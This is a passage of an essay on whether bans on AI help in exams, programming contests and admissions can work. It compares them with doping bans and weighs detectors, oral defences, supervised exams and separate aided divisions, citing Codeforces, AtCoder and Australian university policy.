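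"Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport" argues that the ban gives cheats an advantage over honest athletes, because testers reach only 10 to 15% of athletes and struggle to detect drugs such as EPO, which mimic natural hormones. It also argues that the ban makes sport more dangerous, because an athlete who has to hide a drug looks for one that testers can't find rather than one that is safe. If officials allowed safe drugs, honest athletes could use them too, and officials could check athletes' health instead of hunting for most drugs. For example, they could exclude anyone whose blood is more than 50% red cells, whether the cause is EPO, an altitude tent or an unusual gene.

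Some of this is doubtful even for sport. Savulescu and Foddy expected legal drugs to be affordable, since EPO cost about $122 a month and an altitude tent around $7,000. But *Watching risk*, an article about the first Enhanced Games, argues that richer athletes still had better access to drug programmes run by doctors, and that medical supervision didn't end the secrecy about what people took.

Bans on AI fail in some settings but not in others. An exam is easier to police than doping, because an invigilator only has to watch a candidate for three hours, while anti-doping officials can't watch an athlete for months. *FAIR*, a study of programming contests by Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes how officials at the international finals search contestants on the way in and keep their computers off the internet. It describes outside help there as virtually impossible. A ban is much harder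 to enforce for an essay written at home.

The health argument hardly applies to chatbots. A student who has to hide her use of one is still harmed, though less seriously, because she can't ask her teacher how to use it well.

Lifting the ban also does less for honest people when the aid is AI. A cyclist who takes legal EPO still has to ride the race. In Spiegel Online's *The Ethics of Sports 'We Need an Open Market for Doping'*, Savulescu says that steroids "only augment what you do anyway". He would rule out genetic manipulation for now, and also drugs that, for example, shorten reaction times, because they would change sport too much. Savulescu and Foddy also exclude aids that corrupt the nature of an activity, such as flippers in swimming. A model that solves every problem in a contest is much more like flippers than like EPO, so someone can accept their whole argument and still want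 to ban the model. An honest contestant who entered because she likes solving problems also gains nothing from being allowed to have a model solve them for her.

Their proposal about blood tests applies better to AI assistance. An official who measures red cells doesn't need to know where they came from. In the same way, an examiner who asks a student to explain her essay can learn what she understands without proving who wrote it.

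### How much do honest people lose?

Suppose 1,000 people enter an online contest that bans AI, and 50 of them use it anyway and take the first 50 places. An honest contestant who should have come 10th now comes about 60th. That is unfair, but no honest contestant loses more than 50 places, and the 950 honest contestants are still in the right order relative to each other. If the organisers lifted the ban and everyone submitted the model's answers, the ranking would be meaningless.

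For most of the people in this contest, a leaky ban is therefore better than none. It is much worse for an employer who interviews only the top 50, since all of them cheated. Organisers can reasonably rely on a leaky ban for a ranking that people use to track their own progress, but not for one that decides who gets jobs or scholarships.

The master's programme shows that honest applicants don't always lose out. Isley and colleagues found that essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower than that of otherwise similar applicants, or about 3.5 points lower for the average applicant who used AI. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the gap rose to about 6 points.

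The study compared applicants on several hundred characteristics, but those who used AI may still have differed from the others in ways their files didn't show. A likely explanation is that admissions officers noticed the AI and disliked it. Five officers rated a sample of essays, about half of them written by AI. They gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality and for whether AI had actually written them.

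This informal penalty protects honest applicants only on average. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written. Some applicants who obeyed the rule probably lost marks because their writing resembled a chatbot's.

### The Codeforces rule

In September 2024, Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of the programming site Codeforces, announced limits on AI in its contests. Contestants may use it to translate a problem, complete a line of code or write routine code for reading input. They may not give a model any part of the problem to solve, or ask it to find the bug after the site rejects their program. Outside contests, they may use AI however they like.

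Codeforces said it would still treat matching programs as evidence of cheating unless the code was already public. When a reader doubted that this would catch people who used AI, the site admitted that "we cannot enforce all the rules strictly" online. It added that it had never been able to tell whether a contestant was secretly working with a large team either, and that it hoped most people would keep following the rules.

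Yao describes Codeforces as having no enforced restriction on AI, though it does remove some cheats from its results. Pan and colleagues examined 336 rated contests from 2022 to 2025 and found that officials removed around 2 to 3% of participants in the two easiest divisions and 0.18% in the hardest. These figures cover every kind of cheating, and they didn't rise after the new rule. Over the same period, more contestants wrote in Python and more submitted correct programs at almost perfectly regular intervals. Both changes might come from AI use, but people also choose Python for other reasons, and the researchers don't treat either change as proof that any particular contestant cheated.

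In 2025, Pan and colleagues also surveyed 207 contestants and interviewed 37 contestants, coaches, problem setters and officials. In the survey, 89% agreed that using AI in an official contest is essentially cheating, and 88% were willing to follow whatever rules the organisers set. Only 61% trusted the organisers to enforce the rules fairly, and about half were satisfied with how the organisers were handling AI use. Three quarters wanted contestants to disclose any AI use. Respondents split almost evenly on whether to allow minor help such as translation, and on whether to allow some AI in the higher divisions only.

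People who volunteer for a survey about fairness may be more honest than average, or may want to seem so. One interviewee condemned AI-assisted cheating and later appeared on a volunteer-run list of suspected AI users. The interviewee denied using AI but admitted borrowing ideas from classmates during the contest, called the label "unlucky but reasonable", and opened a new account.

New accounts are a serious weakness of online bans, because they make punishment cheap. An official at another site told the researchers that his team could catch 200 AI users in one evening and see them return the next week. Suppose cheating brings a contestant 10 units if she gets away with it and costs her 50 if officials catch her. With a probability *q* of being caught, her expected gain is

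10(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 10 − 60*q*,

so she is better off honest once *q* exceeds one in six. If she can open a new account and the penalty is worth only 2 units, cheating pays until *q* reaches five in six.

In October 2025, the Japanese site AtCoder announced in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* that it was extending its AI restrictions to its top series of contests. Contestants may now use generative AI only to translate problems, with an instruction that AtCoder prescribes. In an earlier notice, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC*, AtCoder wrote that competitive programming had always depended on participants' consciences, and said it was considering legal action if many people clearly broke the rules.

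### Why a detector doesn't solve the problem

Suppose 1,000 students hand in scripts and 50 of them have used AI against the rules. A detector flags 80% of AI-written scripts and 2% of honest ones. It flags 40 of the 50 AI users and 19 of the 950 honest students, so almost a third of the 59 students it flags are innocent.

A teacher can't use the detector's error rates alone to decide how far to trust a flag. She also needs to know how many students use AI.

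| Students who used AI, out of 1,000 | AI users flagged | Honest students flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| 200 | 160 | 16 | 9% |
| 560 | 448 | 9 | 2% |

A detector's flag is least likely to be correct in classes where nearly everyone is honest. In a class where most students use AI, a flag is usually correct, but the detector still misses 112 students who used AI and wrongly flags nine who did not.

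The best current detectors may have fewer false alarms than this. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged virtually none of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested GPTZero and a rival, Pangram, on 306 abstracts from academic papers published between 2013 and 2015, and neither detector flagged any. But with a sample that size, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean nine or ten innocent students flagged in the example.

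Other detectors are far worse. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared several on the same academic texts, all written before ChatGPT, and found false-alarm rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. A teacher who uses the first free detector she finds may pick one with a high false-alarm rate.

People who write in a second language have particular reason to worry about being falsely flagged by AI detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. It also warns that this result may not hold for current detectors. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero raised more false alarms for international applicants, so the problem now seems to depend on the detector.

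Even a detector that never flags purely human writing can flag honest students if the rules allow some AI help. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of the human abstracts. The detectors then flagged between 38% and 80% of them, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. Suppose 190 of the 950 honest students had used AI to polish their own essays, as their university permitted. At those rates, a detector would flag roughly 70 to 150 of them, alongside the 40 real offenders. A flag may be right that AI chose many of the words, but it doesn't show who worked out the argument.

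(The instruction in this experiment asked for a rewrite, so students who only have their grammar corrected may be safer. Detectors also miss most AI-written text that somebody has deliberately disguised.)

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that all detectors produce both false positives and false negatives, and that the length of a text affects their accuracy. It recommends that institutions agree on how to use detectors instead of leaving this to each teacher, but it doesn't recommend banning them.

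A teacher can reasonably use a detector to help decide which students to interview. Suppose she interviews the 59 flagged students for 15 minutes each, which takes about 15 hours. If she recognises 90% of those who don't understand their own essays and misjudges 5% of the others, she will fail 36 of the 50 AI users and one innocent student, while the other 14 AI users will get through. This assumes that her mistakes are independent of the detector's, which they may not be, since a nervous student writing and speaking in a second language might do badly with both.

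She could also choose students at random. Pan and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from one contestant, who proposed a short oral check on a random share of accepted programs after each round. If an interview catches 90% of AI users, checking one student in five gives each AI user an 18% chance of being caught, just over the one in six that made cheating not worth the risk in the calculation above. Random checks take more time than following up flags, but they don't single out people for how they write.

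### What else can organisers do?

The alternatives to detection serve different purposes, and most of them cost more.

| Remedy | What it protects | Money | Access | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam | Measuring and ranking unaided skill | Rooms, invigilators and travel | Harder for people who live far away or work badly in an exam hall | Little loss in a hall, more with a camera at home |
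| Oral defence | Checking that people understand work they did elsewhere | Examiners' time | Harder for anxious speakers and people using a second language | Recordings, if candidates can appeal |
| Aided and unaided divisions | Contests that people value for different reasons | A second set of prizes | Richer entrants can buy more AI in the aided division | Depends on how organisers check the unaided one |
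| Marking the process | Practice and learning | Teachers' time to read drafts | Harder for people who plan in their heads and write quickly | High if software records every keystroke |
| No ranking | Taking part for its own sake | Very little | Open to everyone, but unknown people lose a way to get noticed | No loss |

Supervised exams work best when an organiser needs to know what someone can do alone. They are a poor substitute for long projects, because a three-hour exam can't fit in ten weeks of research. Running them remotely saves travel but creates other difficulties. One problem setter suggested to Pan and colleagues that all contestants use a locked-down browser supplied by the organisers. An official replied that it would be expensive to maintain around the world and would disadvantage people with slow computers or poor connections.

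An oral defence can follow almost any kind of work. If 1,000 students each have a 15-minute defence with one examiner, the university needs 250 hours of examiners' time, or 500 with two examiners in the room to make the marks more consistent. A defence can also still work when students have used some AI. A student who started from a model's essay and studied it until she could answer every question understands the subject, so she deserves to pass if the examiner wanted to test understanding. She may still be unable to write a good essay, which matters if the course was meant to teach writing.

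Separate divisions let people use AI without lying about it. Organisers then have to make the unaided division attractive without making it worth cheating in. Macaulay and colleagues report that in hacking contests, human-only rankings without prizes drew few entrants. But if organisers add a large prize and hold the contest online, they again have a ban they can't enforce. One solution is to hold the early rounds online for little reward and bring the best entrants to a supervised final. This costs much less than supervising everyone, though cheats can still take some of the places in the final.

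RitzSec, an online hacking contest, enforced a partial ban on AI without a supervised final. According to Macaulay and colleagues, it allowed limited use of AI but not solutions produced entirely by AI. Teams that wanted a prize had to write up how they had solved the puzzles, and the organisers interviewed the top teams about the hardest ones. They banned about 100 teams afterwards. They used suspicious timing to decide which teams to investigate, but never as the sole reason for a ban.

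An unaided division would be even harder to police in correspondence chess. In 2025, engine-free events did not get majority support in the rules committee of the game's governing body. Players who want to play without engines can still agree to trust each other in private games, where they have no title to gain by cheating.

When a teacher marks the process, students hand in notes and drafts as well as the finished essay. This gives them a reason to do the intermediate work, and lets the teacher correct a weak argument before the student has written 3,000 words based on it. Drafts are better evidence of who did the work than a finished text alone, but they are far from conclusive. Karr and colleagues recommend considering them together with the student's account of which AI she used and her explanation of the essay. Software that records how a document develops would add evidence, but many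 students would reasonably object to a university watching them type.

Dropping the ranking takes away much of the reason to cheat. One contestant told Pan and colleagues that employers encourage the trade in solutions by relying too much on a single leaderboard. If Codeforces stopped publishing ratings, people who enjoy the problems could still solve them, but a self-taught programmer from an unknown university would lose one of the few ways to show an employer that she is good. The same remedy does less harm in a classroom, where a teacher can leave weekly exercises unmarked and rank students only on the exam. Some students will then skip the exercises, so the teacher may want to give a little credit for a serious attempt.

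### Secured and open assessment

Australian universities have gone furthest in combining these remedies. In 2025 the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into two kinds. Students take "secure" assessments under supervision, and the teacher decides whether they can use AI. In "open" assessments, such as most essays and projects, students may use AI, and teachers are supposed to help them use it well. The university has therefore dropped bans it can't enforce, but can still find out what students can do alone.

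Australia's higher-education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, supported reform of this kind in guidance published in September 2025. It considers AI use almost impossible to detect with certainty. Universities can secure some assessments in every course, secure assessments at chosen points across a degree, or combine the two.

The cost depends heavily on how many assessments are supervised. A three-year degree might have 24 courses with three pieces of assessed work in each, and supervising all 72 would be very expensive. Supervising one per course would reduce the number to 24, and supervising two a year would reduce it to six. But with only six, each exam matters much more, and a student who has let AI do her work may go months before finding out how little she knows.

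The division also fails if universities average the two kinds of mark. Suppose each counts for half of a course and the pass mark is 50. A student who gets 90 for open work, largely with AI, and 20 in the supervised exam averages 55 and passes, although the exam showed that she can't do what the course was meant to teach. To prevent this, the university has to make students pass the supervised exam separately. It could also print the two marks side by side, so that an employer can see which one was earned without AI.

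Professional bodies have a simpler decision, because many only need to know whether a candidate is competent to practise. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which examines trainee accountants in many countries, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that it would stop offering them from March 2026, except in special circumstances, because cheating had become too hard to prevent. Most candidates now have to travel to an exam centre, which is a heavy burden for those who live a day's journey away. The association could reduce this burden by paying for more centres or helping with fares.
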